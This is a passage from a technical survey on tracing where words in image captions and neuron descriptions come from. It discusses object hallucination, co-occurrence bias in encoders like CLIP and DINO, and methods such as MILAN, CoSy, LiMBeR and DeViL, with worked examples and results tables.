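| Att2In, which uses attention | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| TopDown | 8.4% | 11.3% |
| Neural Baby Talk | 7.4% | 6.2% |

The rate rose by about a third for the first three captioners. Neural Baby Talk improved, but the comparison is unfair because its object detector's training data included the test pictures.

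The increase does not show whether the problem lies in vision or language, because the split removes the same pairs from both the training pictures and the training captions. The two test sets also contain different pictures, and the Robust pictures may be harder for other reasons. Testing a captioner that saw the pairs in training and one that did not on the same pictures would avoid this difference in difficulty.

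In *Neural Baby Talk*, captions mentioned the new pair of objects in 42.4% of cases. Giving the captioner the correct position and category of every object raised the figure only to 45.7%, which suggests that most of the omissions were not failures to detect the objects. However, people also leave things out of captions, and the paper has no equivalent figure for familiar pairs.

Image consistency was lower on the Robust split, while language consistency was similar for all versions of TopDown. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that language strongly biases all these captioners. But unusual combinations of objects may make the image-only classifier less reliable, which would lower image consistency even if the captioners used the image as much as before.

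### Image models learn co-occurrence too

An error can match the image-only classifier without coming from visual evidence of the object. As in the earlier calculation with fish captions, features that encode only fish can still make "man" likely. Measured by image consistency, the word would then appear to come from the image, although the features cannot distinguish pictures with a man from pictures without one.

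Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, found that a COCO classifier from the same period depended strongly on context. They edited single objects out of pictures and filled the gaps with background. Then they compared the classifier's score for an object when they removed it with its scores when they removed one of its neighbours instead. In about 34% of cases, the picture without the object scored higher than at least one picture that still contained it. For computer mice, this happened more than 90% of the time. In one picture, "person" scored higher when only a kite remained than when only the person did.

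Newer encoders have not eliminated this dependence. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a linear probe on DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without captions. The probe's F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections, was 71.8% when objects appeared in typical company and 63.2% when they did not. The paper also used generated scenes with combinations that never occur in COCO's training pictures. People identified the main object 98.3% of the time when it appeared alone and 97.3% of the time in these scenes. For a version of DINOv3 further trained on COCO, the figures were 98% when the object appeared alone and 67% in these scenes.

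These results do not show whether the association is in the encoder or in the classifier trained on top of it. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Aubret, Triesch and Teulière, 2026) looks for the association directly in encoders. Many encoders learn by giving similar features to two random crops of the same photograph. If one crop shows food and the other shows a fork, the encoder may learn to represent food and forks similarly.

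The researchers tested this on cut-out objects with no background, checking whether an object's features were closer to those of another object from the same setting, such as a kitchen, than to those of objects from nine other settings. This was true 43.5% of the time for DINO, an earlier encoder trained without captions, compared with 10% by chance. The figure was 50.3% in the projection head, extra layers that researchers usually discard after training. Objects from the same setting can also look alike, as forks and knives do, so co-occurrence may not explain the whole effect. But the word "fork" could still come from an encoder that represents food, without any influence from captions.

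### Correct guesses and causes

CHAIR and the consistency scores cover only wrong words. If a man is in the picture, CHAIR counts "man" as correct, even if the captioner added it from a learned association rather than visual evidence. Suppose a captioner adds "man" in this way to its descriptions of 100 fish pictures, and 60 of the pictures contain a man. The method can examine only the 40 errors. If 95 of the pictures contained a man, there would be only five errors to examine. The more reliable an association is, the harder it is to detect with this method, which is a serious problem for fish that people are usually photographed holding.

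Consistency is also a correlation, so it does not establish what caused the error. The language model predicted "fork", so the word was predictable from the text, but the captioner might still have mistaken a knife for a fork. To find the cause, researchers have to change the captioner's own input and see whether the word changes.

Newer systems replaced these captioners long ago, but researchers still compare predictions with and without the image. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, replace the picture with a blank grey one and check whether a current model still predicts the same wrong word after the same text. The model therefore serves as its own text-only model. If it still predicts the word, the word probably comes from language, though language may have contributed even if the prediction changes.

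## MILAN: subtracting how common a description is

The comparisons in the previous section estimate how predictable a word is from text alone, but they leave the caption unchanged. MILAN, a method for describing single neurons, uses a similar estimate to choose the text. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. A neuron here is one unit of a network, and its activation is the number it produces for each region of a picture. MILAN looks for a description that fits the regions where the neuron is most active, and penalizes descriptions that people would often give for any neuron.

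### From a neuron to a description

MILAN runs a collection of pictures through the network and keeps the 15 that activate a given neuron most. In each of these pictures, a mask highlights the region where the activation is within the neuron's top 1%. E is the set of highlighted regions.

For each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, the researchers asked three people to summarise what the highlighted regions show. A captioning model trained on these answers estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d for the regions E. A small language model trained on the text of the answers estimates the text prior p(d), the probability that a person would give d regardless of the neuron.

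The captioning model receives the pictures and masks, and processes them with a separate encoder, a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. It never receives the features of the network being explained, so that network influences the description only by determining which regions are in E. If the description of a fish neuron mentions a man, the man may be in the pictures, or the word may come from associations in ResNet-101 or from the habits of the people who wrote the training descriptions.

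### Full and partial subtraction

MILAN starts from pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more probable a description becomes once the regions are known:

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

By Bayes' rule, this equals log p(E | d) − log p(E). The last term is the same for every description of a given neuron, so full subtraction removes the text prior and ranks descriptions only by how well they predict the regions.

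In practice, full subtraction produces disfluent text. Common words such as "the" make a description more probable in general, so the formula penalises them. A garbled phrase that nobody would write gains the most, because its p(d) is tiny. MILAN therefore subtracts only a fraction λ of the prior:

wpmi(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2

This is weighted pointwise mutual information. MILAN first finds 50 candidate descriptions by beam search, which keeps the 50 most probable partial descriptions at each step. The subtraction then reorders the finished candidates, so it cannot recover the best description if that description is not among the 50. Some later methods instead subtract a prior at each word during generation.

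| Description (all values invented) | log p(d given E) | log p(d) | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.2 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "man holding a fish" | −2.8 | −4 | −2.8 | **−2.0** | 1.2 |
| "fish" | −3.0 | −6 | −3.0 | **−1.8** | 3.0 |
| "fish man hand fish" | −9.0 | −16 | −9.0 | **−5.8** | 7.0 |

Without subtraction, "man holding a fish" scores highest. With λ = 0.2, or any other value between 0.1 and 0.6, "fish" scores highest. With full subtraction, the garbled phrase does.

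A weight of 0.2 corrects only mildly for how common a description is. By Bayes' rule, the weighted score equals log p(E | d) + 0.8 log p(d) plus a constant, so it keeps 80% of the log prior.

### When the subtraction removes something true

With natural logarithms, the invented values make "man holding a fish" about 7.4 times as probable as "fish" for an arbitrary neuron, but only 1.2 times as probable for this one. The pictures lower the odds of mentioning a man, so "fish" is a sensible choice.

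Now suppose that the neuron does respond to men holding fish, and that the captioning model, which is imperfect, gives the same probabilities. MILAN again chooses "fish", which is now too broad, because the formula penalises a common description whether or not it is true. MILAN would choose the true description only if the captioning model made it at least 1.5 times as probable as "fish" given the regions.

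Some neurons depend on context. Hernandez and colleagues open their paper with one that activates on grass near animals but not on grass without them. If people often mention animals when they describe grass, a stronger subtraction could remove the animals from this neuron's description and make it less accurate.

The subtraction can also make an unwanted "man" more likely, because it uses the probability of the complete description, and longer descriptions are usually rarer. If log p(d) for "man holding a fish" were −9 instead of −4, its score would be −1.0, and its lead over "fish" would grow from 0.2 to 0.8. This could happen even if descriptions of fish often mention a man, because people might word those descriptions in many different ways, each rare. The confound depends on how often "man" accompanies "fish", which MILAN does not measure directly.

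### Agreement with people who saw the same pictures

To test the subtraction, the researchers trained MILAN on all but one network and compared its descriptions of the remaining network with the human ones. They used BERTScore, which uses a language model's word vectors to measure how similar two texts are. The last column shows how well the human annotators agreed with one another.

| Network and training data | Without subtraction | With subtraction | Between annotators |
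|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .34 | .38 | .25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | .31 | .37 | .27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | .27 | .35 | .21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | .30 | .31 | .17 |

Agreement rose for all four networks, although the paper gives no error ranges and a gain of .01 may be noise. MILAN's descriptions matched people's descriptions more closely than people's matched one another. This may be because MILAN writes typical descriptions, which tend to be fairly close to everyone's.

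These scores support the claim that partial subtraction brings the text closer to what people write about the 15 pictures. They are much weaker evidence about the neuron, because the annotators saw only the pictures that MILAN saw. Suppose all 15 show a man holding a fish. At least three kinds of neuron could have selected them:

| The neuron responds to | Man holding a fish | Fish alone | Man alone |
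|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | strong | strong | weak |
| Men | strong | weak | strong |
| Men holding fish | strong | weak | weak |

The annotators see only examples from the first column, where the three neurons behave identically. More annotators would not help, because the missing evidence is in the other two columns. The masks help a little, since a highlighted fish suggests the neuron does not respond to men in general. But a neuron can be active over the fish because of the man beside it, just as the grass neuron is active over grass but depends on animals.

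Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested a related kind of human evaluation, in which raters judge whether a description fits the pictures that activate a neuron most. This measures recall, the share of those pictures that the description fits. The researchers took labels that suited a neuron and made them too broad by adding randomly chosen pictures until each label covered about twice as many. A good measure should score the broader labels lower, but recall did not fall for any neuron. By this measure, "animal" would score as high as "fish" for a neuron that responds only to fish.

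MILAN also sometimes describes what is outside the masks. For one unit in DINO, people described the highlighted regions as "the crowd", while MILAN wrote "Athletes". Hernandez and colleagues classify this as mistaking the context for the highlighted region. The captioning model attends mostly to that region, but the features from deeper layers of ResNet-101 also carry information about the surroundings. "Athletes" could therefore have come from the picture, or from a tendency to mention athletes where there are crowds. The same mistake with a fish neuron would produce "man" even if the mask covered only the fish.

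### Blurred faces and printed words

Two of MILAN's applications are more informative about the explained networks than its agreement with annotators. In one, Hernandez and colleagues used networks that Yang and colleagues had trained on ImageNet pictures with blurred faces, and searched MILAN's descriptions for words such as "face" and "nose". MILAN identified 213 face neurons in networks trained on ordinary pictures and 142 in those trained on blurred faces. The captioning model and the text prior were the same for both groups, so they cannot explain the difference by themselves, though they could still have contributed some of the face labels in each group.

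The other application tested whether a classifier used the information that MILAN described. The researchers printed the correct class name in the corner of half the training pictures and a random class name on every test picture. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units they examined. Deleting 13 of those units raised test accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while a similar procedure that ignored the descriptions gained less than one point. The printed words had therefore misled the classifier, and the descriptions helped to find the units responsible. (The researchers used the misleading pictures to decide how many units to delete. Without them, the gain was 3.1 points.)

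This ablation is good evidence that "text" describes those units as a group. It does not validate MILAN's other descriptions, and text in a corner is easier to separate from its surroundings than a man is from the fish he is holding.

### CoSy: drawing the description

If a description of a neuron is accurate, new pictures that match it should activate the neuron. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) test this in *CoSy*. They prompt an image generator with "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the description, and generate 50 pictures. They then compare the neuron's activation on these pictures with its activation on a control set of ordinary photographs.

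One score, AUC, compares every generated picture with every control picture and is the share of these pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more. A useless description scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The other score, MAD, is the difference between the average activations for generated and control pictures, divided by the standard deviation for the control pictures. The researchers checked the method on output neurons, whose correct label is the name of their category. Correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names had 0.44 to 0.49.

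They then tested three description methods on 50 neurons near the end of each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to choose from a list of words, and INVERT chooses from a dataset's labels.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
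| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN's average AUC was close to chance. INVERT had an advantage because it chooses its labels by maximising AUC, but CLIP-Dissect had no such advantage. Subtraction is probably not the main cause of MILAN's low scores, since CLIP-Dissect also subtracts, using a form of weighted pointwise mutual information.

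Some of MILAN's descriptions, such as "similar patterns" or "nothing", were too vague to draw. Kopf and colleagues think this contributed significantly to its low scores. A low score can therefore mean either that the description is wrong or that the generator cannot draw it.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) later compared methods without a generator. It used SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to estimate how well each description fits every picture in ImageNet's validation set, then measured the correlation between these estimates and the neuron's activations. MILAN scored 0.092 for ResNet-50 and 0.019 for a vision transformer, the lowest of eight methods that give one concept per neuron. The best method scored 0.241 and 0.297, although it had used SigLIP to choose its labels. The transformer result is also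 somewhat unfair to MILAN, which needs a map of where a neuron is active. The transformer's neurons gave only one number per picture, so the researchers filled the whole map with that number.

These results are a good reason to test any single MILAN description further before trusting it. But they give little information about how often MILAN adds a plausible companion such as "man", because an average score does not distinguish that error from others.

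### What a generated picture cannot rule out

CoSy is poorly suited to detecting an unnecessary detail in a description, such as "man" in "man holding a fish" when the neuron responds to any fish. Every picture generated from that description contains a fish, so the neuron activates strongly and the description scores almost as well as "fish" would. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found this weakness in both of CoSy's measures, AUC and MAD. In its test, deleting half of the positive examples at random made correct labels too narrow. This lowered AUC for only 53% of neurons and MAD for 60%, while correlation across a whole dataset fell for 99%.

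The generator also tends to draw certain things together, even when the prompt mentions only one of them. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran an object detector on pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The prompt "a person with a disability" produced a wheelchair in nearly 100% of pictures. Prompts about a person running produced a man about 80% of the time, while prompts about a person jogging produced a woman about 60% of the time. A generator may also add a man when the prompt mentions only a fish.

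Such a habit could make a false description look right. Suppose a neuron responds only to men, but its description is "fish". The generator adds a man to 60% of its fish pictures, and 10% of the control pictures contain one. On average, a generated picture with a man activates the neuron more than the 90% of control pictures without one and half of the rest, or 95% in total. A generated picture without a man activates it more than half of the control pictures without one, or 45% of the total. The AUC is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.75, which is higher than MILAN's average for any of the six networks.

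CoSy's checks might not reveal this problem. Kopf and colleagues chose their generator and prompt partly because the pictures they produced were the most similar to real ImageNet photographs of the same category. A generator that adds an angler to a picture of a tench may therefore score better on similarity. Asking for a close-up may reduce the problem by leaving less room for other things.

Asking the generator for a fish without a man is unreliable. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) collects cases in which generators draw things that the prompt excludes, such as a horse in a bathroom when the prompt asked for "no horse anywhere in the scene". *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) reports that diffusion models often fail when a prompt combines things in a way that conflicts with their training data. It is safer to sort the generated pictures by whether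 they actually contain a man. If the neuron is equally active for fish with and without a man, "man" does not belong in the description.

Another option is to edit real photographs. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses an image-editing model to remove the object that a description names, then measures how far the neuron's activation falls. In a photograph of an angler, one could remove only the man or only the fish. As with any ablation, one would also need to make edits of similar size elsewhere in the picture for comparison.

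## Swapping the image encoder or the language model: LiMBeR and DeViL

Another way to trace a word is to replace either the image encoder or the language model and keep the other. If "man" then disappears from descriptions of fish, the replaced component probably contributed to it. Two systems, LiMBeR and DeViL, allow such comparisons, but neither isolates a component completely, because every new pairing of encoder and language model needs a newly trained translator.

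### Three encoders and one language model

In LiMBeR, the linear-layer system from the first section, Merullo and colleagues connected each image encoder to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. They froze both models and trained only the linear layer between them, using about 3 million captioned web images from the CC3M dataset. The layer converts each of the encoder's vectors into 4,096 numbers, the size of GPT-J's word vectors. GPT-J receives these vectors, followed by the words "A picture of", and continues the sentence.

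The three encoders were trained with different amounts of language. BEIT learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, without labels or captions. NFRN50 learned to sort pictures into ImageNet's categories. CLIP learned to match pictures with whole captions. The researchers also tested untrained encoders with random weights and a "blind" GPT-J that answered questions about pictures without receiving them.

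| Encoder | Language in its training | Caption score (CIDEr, COCO) | Questions answered correctly | Animals named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("blind") | none | not tested | 37.0% | not tested |
| NFRN50, random weights | none | 4.8 | 37.4% | 0.4% |
| BEIT | none | 22.3 | 31.7% | 13% |
| NFRN50 | class labels | 36.2 | 39.2% | 43% |
| CLIP | captions | 54.9 | 40.3% | 59% |

GPT-J and the training captions were the same for every encoder, so the text prior alone cannot explain why the caption score rises from 4.8 to 54.9. The encoders also differ in how many vectors they pass on per picture (2 for NFRN50, 144 for CLIP and 196 for BEIT). But a version of BEIT trained further on class labels scored 51.0, more than twice the original's score, which suggests that language in the encoder's training matters more than the number of vectors.

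A word may be missing from the captions because the linear layer failed to pass the information on, even though the encoder had it. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues trained linear probes on the encoders' features. BEIT's features were usually worse than the others for identifying objects, though far better than random ones. But on CIFAR-100, a set of very small pictures, BEIT's probe had an F1 score of 0.57, against 0.47 for NFRN50's.

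Another set of probes was trained on CC3M pictures labeled from their captions, so a picture counted as showing a dog if its caption contained "dog". Objects that these probes could identify generally also appeared in LiMBeR's captions. Taking labels from captions makes the probes' training similar to the translator's, but a probe for "man" can then pick up the caption writers' habit of mentioning men with fish. A test of whether the encoder represents men should use labels from people who looked at the pictures.

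### When the noun is more specific than the features

BEIT often led GPT-J to name a similar animal instead of the correct one. The researchers tested this on 37,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, with a list of 85 properties such as "stripes" and "claws". For captions that didn't name the correct animal, they measured how close the best-matching word was to the correct one in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. The average similarity was 0.80 for BEIT, 0.81 for NFRN50 and 0.79 for CLIP. They conclude that all three encoders convey visual properties about equally well.

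This measure can show only small differences, since an animal chosen at random scores 0.76. Comparing the animals' properties is more informative. Average precision was 0.71 for random animals, 0.74 for the random encoder, 0.89 for BEIT, 0.96 for NFRN50 and 0.98 for CLIP. Correct names also raise this score, which favours NFRN50 and CLIP. But BEIT rarely produced the correct name, so its score is fairly good evidence that its features convey something like "large animal of the savanna".

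If the features indicate only a small furry animal, GPT-J still has to produce a noun. It may produce "rabbit" or "squirrel", and either the translator or the language model determines which. The same could happen with "man" if an encoder represents only a hand, or only that someone is present. The word would then be partly faithful, but a test for whether "man" is present would miss this.

### What remains without a working encoder

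Blind GPT-J receives only the question, so its accuracy shows how well it can answer from its text prior alone. The random-encoder model is a different control because it still has the trained linear layer, which can steer GPT-J towards the kind of text found in captions. Without worked examples in the prompt, the blind model answered 20.6% of questions correctly and the random NFRN50 answered 25.3%. Some of this gain may come from the picture, because random weights can still pass on rough information about colour and brightness.

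Such a baseline can name some animals correctly by accident. With the random NFRN50, GPT-J correctly named 9% of the horses, 8% of the lions, 2% of the deer and almost none of the other 47 animals. GPT-J may simply tend to mention horses, lions and deer whatever the picture shows. If an explanation method named horses correctly 9% of the time, that would therefore be little evidence that the encoder represents horses.

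The overall question-answering scores suggest that even CLIP adds little, only 3.4 percentage points over the blind model. A breakdown by the opening words of the question gives a different impression:

| Question begins | Blind | Random NFRN50 | BEIT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "what animal is" | 10.2% | 10.8% | 16.8% | 63.6% |
| "what room is" | 15.0% | 19.9% | 24.0% | 65.9% |
| "what color is the" | 30.5% | 33.1% | 28.9% | 40.3% |
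| "is there a" | 60.6% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 58.6% |
| "is the man" | 61.9% | 62.2% | 58.9% | 59.2% |
| "how many" | 33.6% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 23.3% |

There seems to be a clear pattern here, although Merullo and colleagues noticed no significant one. CLIP's features help greatly when the answer is the name of something visible. On yes-or-no and counting questions, GPT-J did better without the picture, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a lot, so asking this system "is there a man?" would be a poor way to find out what CLIP represents. BEIT's features made GPT-J worse at most of these questions than it was with no picture.

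Neither baseline can reveal a pairing of fish with "man" in the linear layer, since that takes effect only when fish features arrive.

### The beach and the sandcastle

A separate problem is "LM runoff", in which GPT-J adds details based on the text it has already written rather than on the image. For example, it can add a sandcastle after writing "the beach". Merullo and colleagues consider the scope of this problem "very limited" because their results on several large datasets show that some image information reaches GPT-J. They added the blind model as a further control.

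The comparison with random encoders gives a reasonable answer to LiMBeR's question of whether a linear layer can carry information from an image encoder to a language model. But it is little help in estimating how often a particular detail is runoff, because the language model infers such details from a correct word, and the random encoders rarely provided one. The blind model is not much help either, because it never recognises the beach that would make a sandcastle likely.

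Runoff can make one encoder look better than another at recognizing something that neither represents. Imagine 1,000 beach pictures, 300 of which show a surfboard. Encoder A identifies 900 of the beaches and encoder B identifies 300, but neither represents surfboards. After writing "beach", GPT-J adds a surfboard 30% of the time.

| All values invented | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Captions that mention a surfboard | 270 | 90 |
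| Of these, correct | 81 | 27 |
| Share of the 300 surfboards mentioned (recall) | 27% | 9% |
| Share of mentions that are correct (precision) | 30% | 30% |

Encoder A appears to find three times as many surfboards. Only precision reveals the guessing, because it is no higher than the share of beach pictures that contain a surfboard. In LiMBeR's captions, recall of common nouns was highest for CLIP and lowest for BEIT, and this kind of guessing could explain some of that difference.

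A direct test would give GPT-J the words "A picture of the beach" without any image and count how often it mentions a sandcastle, then repeat this with the features of beach pictures with and without sandcastles added. If the features influence the text, GPT-J should mention sandcastles more often for pictures that contain them. Until someone has done this for many pairs of objects, it seems safer to treat the extent of runoff as unknown. It may well be greater in TExplain, whose sentences must have at least 20 words.

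### DeViL as a two-way swap

*DeViL* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) can describe the features from any layer of an image encoder and any location in the picture. A 12-layer transformer translates these features into ten vectors, which a frozen language model receives as a prompt. The transformer was trained on CC3M, where each caption describes a whole picture, so the method averages the features over all locations during training. It also randomly omits some locations and layers so that the transformer learns to handle partial input. After training, the transformer can translate the features from a single location.

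When whole layers were not omitted during training, the caption score for features from the last layer alone fell from 73.73 to 4.73. The encoder was the same, but the translator had never received one layer by itself. Fluent but irrelevant text can therefore mean that the translator is receiving unfamiliar input, rather than that the encoder's features lack information.

The paper tested four combinations of encoder and language model. GPT-2 and OPT are both small language models trained on text.

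| Encoder | CIDEr with GPT-2 | CIDEr with OPT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | not tested | 65.73 |
| CLIP's ResNet-50 | not tested | 78.41 |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 76.55 | 86.29 |

With OPT fixed, replacing the ImageNet ResNet-50 with CLIP's raised the score by 12.68. With CLIP's vision transformer fixed, replacing GPT-2 with OPT raised it by 9.74. The encoder and the language model therefore seem to affect the captions by similar amounts, but neither comparison changed only one thing. The GPT-2 version also had a smaller translator, with 8 layers instead of 12 and 40 million trained parameters instead of 88 million, so the 9.74 points reflect both the language model and the translator. In the encoder comparison, CLIP had learned from far more pictures as well as from captions.

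Two cells of the table are empty, so we can't tell whether a better language model helps more when the encoder is weak. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) provides a complete grid, with the same translator design for each pair. GPT-4o rated the captions from 1 to 10. The encoder DINOv2 was trained without text, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from captions.

| Language model | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
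|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 6.60 | 6.75 | 4.30 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 6.79 | 6.95 | 4.46 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.08 | 6.77 | 4.54 |

In this grid, changing the encoder shifts the average by up to 2.4 points, almost ten times the maximum shift of 0.25 points from changing the language model. The three language models are similar in size, which probably explains part of the contrast with DeViL.

Swapping one language model for another can reveal only the associations on which the two differ. These models learned from similar kinds of text and probably share many associations, so they may still add a lot that a swap does not reveal. For example, if all three tend to mention a man after a fish, exchanging one for another will not remove "man".

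### What a caption score can say about one word

CIDEr compares the words and short phrases of a caption with those in captions people wrote, and gives more weight to rarer ones. The final score is an average over all pictures, so it is almost useless for tracing a single word. If ten of 1,000 test pictures show a fish, and the wrong word "man" lowers each of their captions' scores by 20 points, the average falls by 0.2, about a fiftieth of the differences between DeViL's versions.

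A system may also score higher by guessing. If most human captions for images of fish mention a man, a system that always adds a man will match them more often than one that describes only the fish. An increase in CIDEr after changing the language model can therefore mean that the system uses the features better, words its captions better or guesses better.

Some of DeViL's descriptions include details that no picture could support. A description of one location in a photograph of a cat begins "the cat's owner said the cat was sitting on the floor". Another description reads "this is a candle that i have been using for a while". These look like fragments of web captions. The phrase "biological species", which DeViL produced for a middle layer's features in pictures of elephants and zebras, also looks like caption text. It is one of the general terms that replaced many specific names in CC3M's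 captions. The encoder may well represent an animal there, but the wording comes from the captions.

The descriptions can also omit things the encoder represents. For one picture, CLIP gave "American Staffordshire Terrier" a probability of 44% among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but DeViL's description mentioned only a dog. Dani and colleagues attribute the omission to the rarity of such names in CC3M.

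### Word maps

DeViL can also locate where a given word fits in an image. For each location, the translator converts the features into a prompt, and the language model assigns a probability to the word. These probabilities form a heat map that shows where a word such as "pizza" or "zebra" is most likely.

Comparing locations removes a constant text prior. Write z₁ and z₂ for the features at two locations and w for the word. By Bayes' rule:

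log p(w | z₁) − log p(w | z₂) = log [ p(z₁ | w) / p(z₁) ] − log [ p(z₂ | w) / p(z₂) ]

The prior p(w) appears in both terms on the left and cancels. If "man" is simply a common word, it is equally common everywhere and the map is flat. A pairing between fish and "man" in the translator does not cancel, because it takes effect only where there are fish features. Here is how a map for "man" might look in a picture that shows a fish and no people:

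| What raises the probability of "man" (all values invented) | On the fish | On the water |
|---|---|---|
| Text prior alone | 5% | 5% |
| Text prior and a pairing in the translator | 15% | 5% |
| Text prior and an association in the encoder | 15% | 5% |

The map rules out the first explanation but cannot distinguish between the other two. If there is a man in the picture, a peak on him is more convincing than a peak on the fish. Even then, the features at one location usually contain some information about the area around it, especially in later layers.

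One of DeViL's failures shows that the translator and language model shape these maps. In a single photograph, the map for "aircraft" was concentrated on the aircraft, but the map for "airplane" was not. The features were identical and the words mean nearly the same thing, so the difference must have arisen after the encoder.

Other maps are good evidence of what the encoder represents. In a picture that contains the written word "pizza", the maps for both CLIP encoders highlighted the writing, while the map for the ImageNet ResNet-50 did not. All three encoders were paired with the same language model and training captions. CLIP is known to respond to written words, and a text prior has no information about where the writing is.

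The comparison between layers is harder to judge. For a picture of a zebra, the strongest maps were for "zebra" in the last layer, "animal" in a middle layer and "pattern" in an earlier one. A single translator handled all the layers, so the words depend on its input. But the translator also receives a signal that identifies the layer, and it may have learned to produce general words for earlier layers because they are more likely to be correct. "Animal" could then reflect the translator's uncertainty about the middle layer's features more than a concept of animals in those features.

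Dani and colleagues also tested whether DeViL's maps mark the regions that the classifier uses. If they do, deleting the marked pixels should quickly lower the score for the predicted class, and adding them to an empty picture should quickly raise it. For the last layer of the ImageNet ResNet-50, DeViL scored 0.466 on deletion, where lower is better, and 0.697 on insertion, where higher is better. Grad-CAM, which has the advantage of using the classifier's gradients, scored 0.342 and 0.763. DeViL's maps therefore show which regions affect the classifier's decision less accurately than Grad-CAM, which was designed for that purpose.

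Maps made directly from CLIP or SigLIP involve no text generator, but they have a related weakness, which is that they can highlight part of an image for an object that isn't there. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) explains why. CLIP represents each word as a vector, and the vectors of related words overlap. If θ is the angle between the vectors for "dog" and "sheep", the "sheep" vector equals cos θ times the "dog" vector plus a remainder. If a method is linear in the word vector, its map for "sheep" therefore contains a fainter copy of its map for "dog". The overlap is substantial, with an average cosine of 0.59 across the names of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

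Their remedy removes from the chosen word's vector whatever it shares with a list of related words. This improved the separation between present and absent objects by 0.3 to 15 percentage points across all nine combinations of model and method. DeViL's maps are not linear in this sense, so the formula does not apply to them exactly. In both cases, though, a map can highlight an object in the picture for a word that does not describe that object.

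### Encoders that learned from captions

CLIP makes it harder to tell whether a word comes from the encoder or from language. Its image encoder was trained alongside a text encoder to place each picture's vector close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. If captions of fish often mention a man, moving fish pictures closer to such captions can reduce the training error even when the man is barely visible. The image features can then come to reflect the caption writers' habit of mentioning a man. An explanation that mentions a man would be faithful to such an encoder, even though the association came from text.

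Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how strongly CLIP depends on pairs of concepts that often appeared together in its training data. They counted how often pairs of words, from a set of 21,718, occurred together in the 400 million captions used to train one version of CLIP. To correct for words that are common everywhere, they used pointwise mutual information, which is also the basis of MILAN's subtraction. They then generated 200,000 pictures that combined an ImageNet object with something else, and tested whether CLIP could identify the object.

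The correlation between the pair's mutual information and CLIP's accuracy was 0.97. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the most associated 5% of pairs than for the least associated 5%. Larger versions of CLIP reduced the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. An image generator may draw unusual pairs less well, which would also lower accuracy. But the researchers found a similar effect, with a correlation of 0.75 and a gap of 10 points, when they pasted small pictures of other objects onto real photographs.

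This is good evidence that co-occurrence affects CLIP as a whole, but weaker evidence about the image encoder, because CLIP identifies an object by comparing the image encoder's output with the text encoder's. The association could be in either encoder, and it could have come from the training pictures as well as their captions.

Qu and Xie tested LLaVA, a larger vision-language model that takes CLIP's image features as input, and found that its accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks also rose with the mutual information of the words in the question and answer. LLaVA tended to answer "yes" when those words often occur together, whatever the correct answer was. This bias does not necessarily come from CLIP, because LLaVA's language model was also exposed to such word pairs in training.

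CLIP also makes errors when it has to connect a colour with an object. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) showed it a lemon beside an eggplant and asked for the lemon's colour, and CLIP chose purple. It was almost always right about pictures of a single fruit or vegetable, but with two in the picture it did worse than chance and chose the other one's colour about 80% of the time.

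The authors suggest that CLIP treats a picture as an unordered bag of concepts. The word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and its yellow colour, so "purple" best accounts for the eggplant. When they gave the fruit and vegetables unusual colours, CLIP chose between the two colours almost at random. An explanation based on such features might mention the right colours and objects but pair them wrongly, even if the language model added nothing.

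The effect also varied with how a model was trained. It was strongest in models trained to match pictures with texts, weaker in those also trained to write captions, and almost absent in OFA, which was trained only to predict text. These models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not fully explain the difference.

BEIT and DINOv2 are therefore more useful than CLIP for tracing where a word in an explanation came from, even though they produce worse captions. They were trained without text, so caption writers' habits can enter the explanation only through the translator or the language model. The two encoders can still learn which objects appear together in pictures, as Aubret and colleagues found for DINO.

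### Where image vectors become readable

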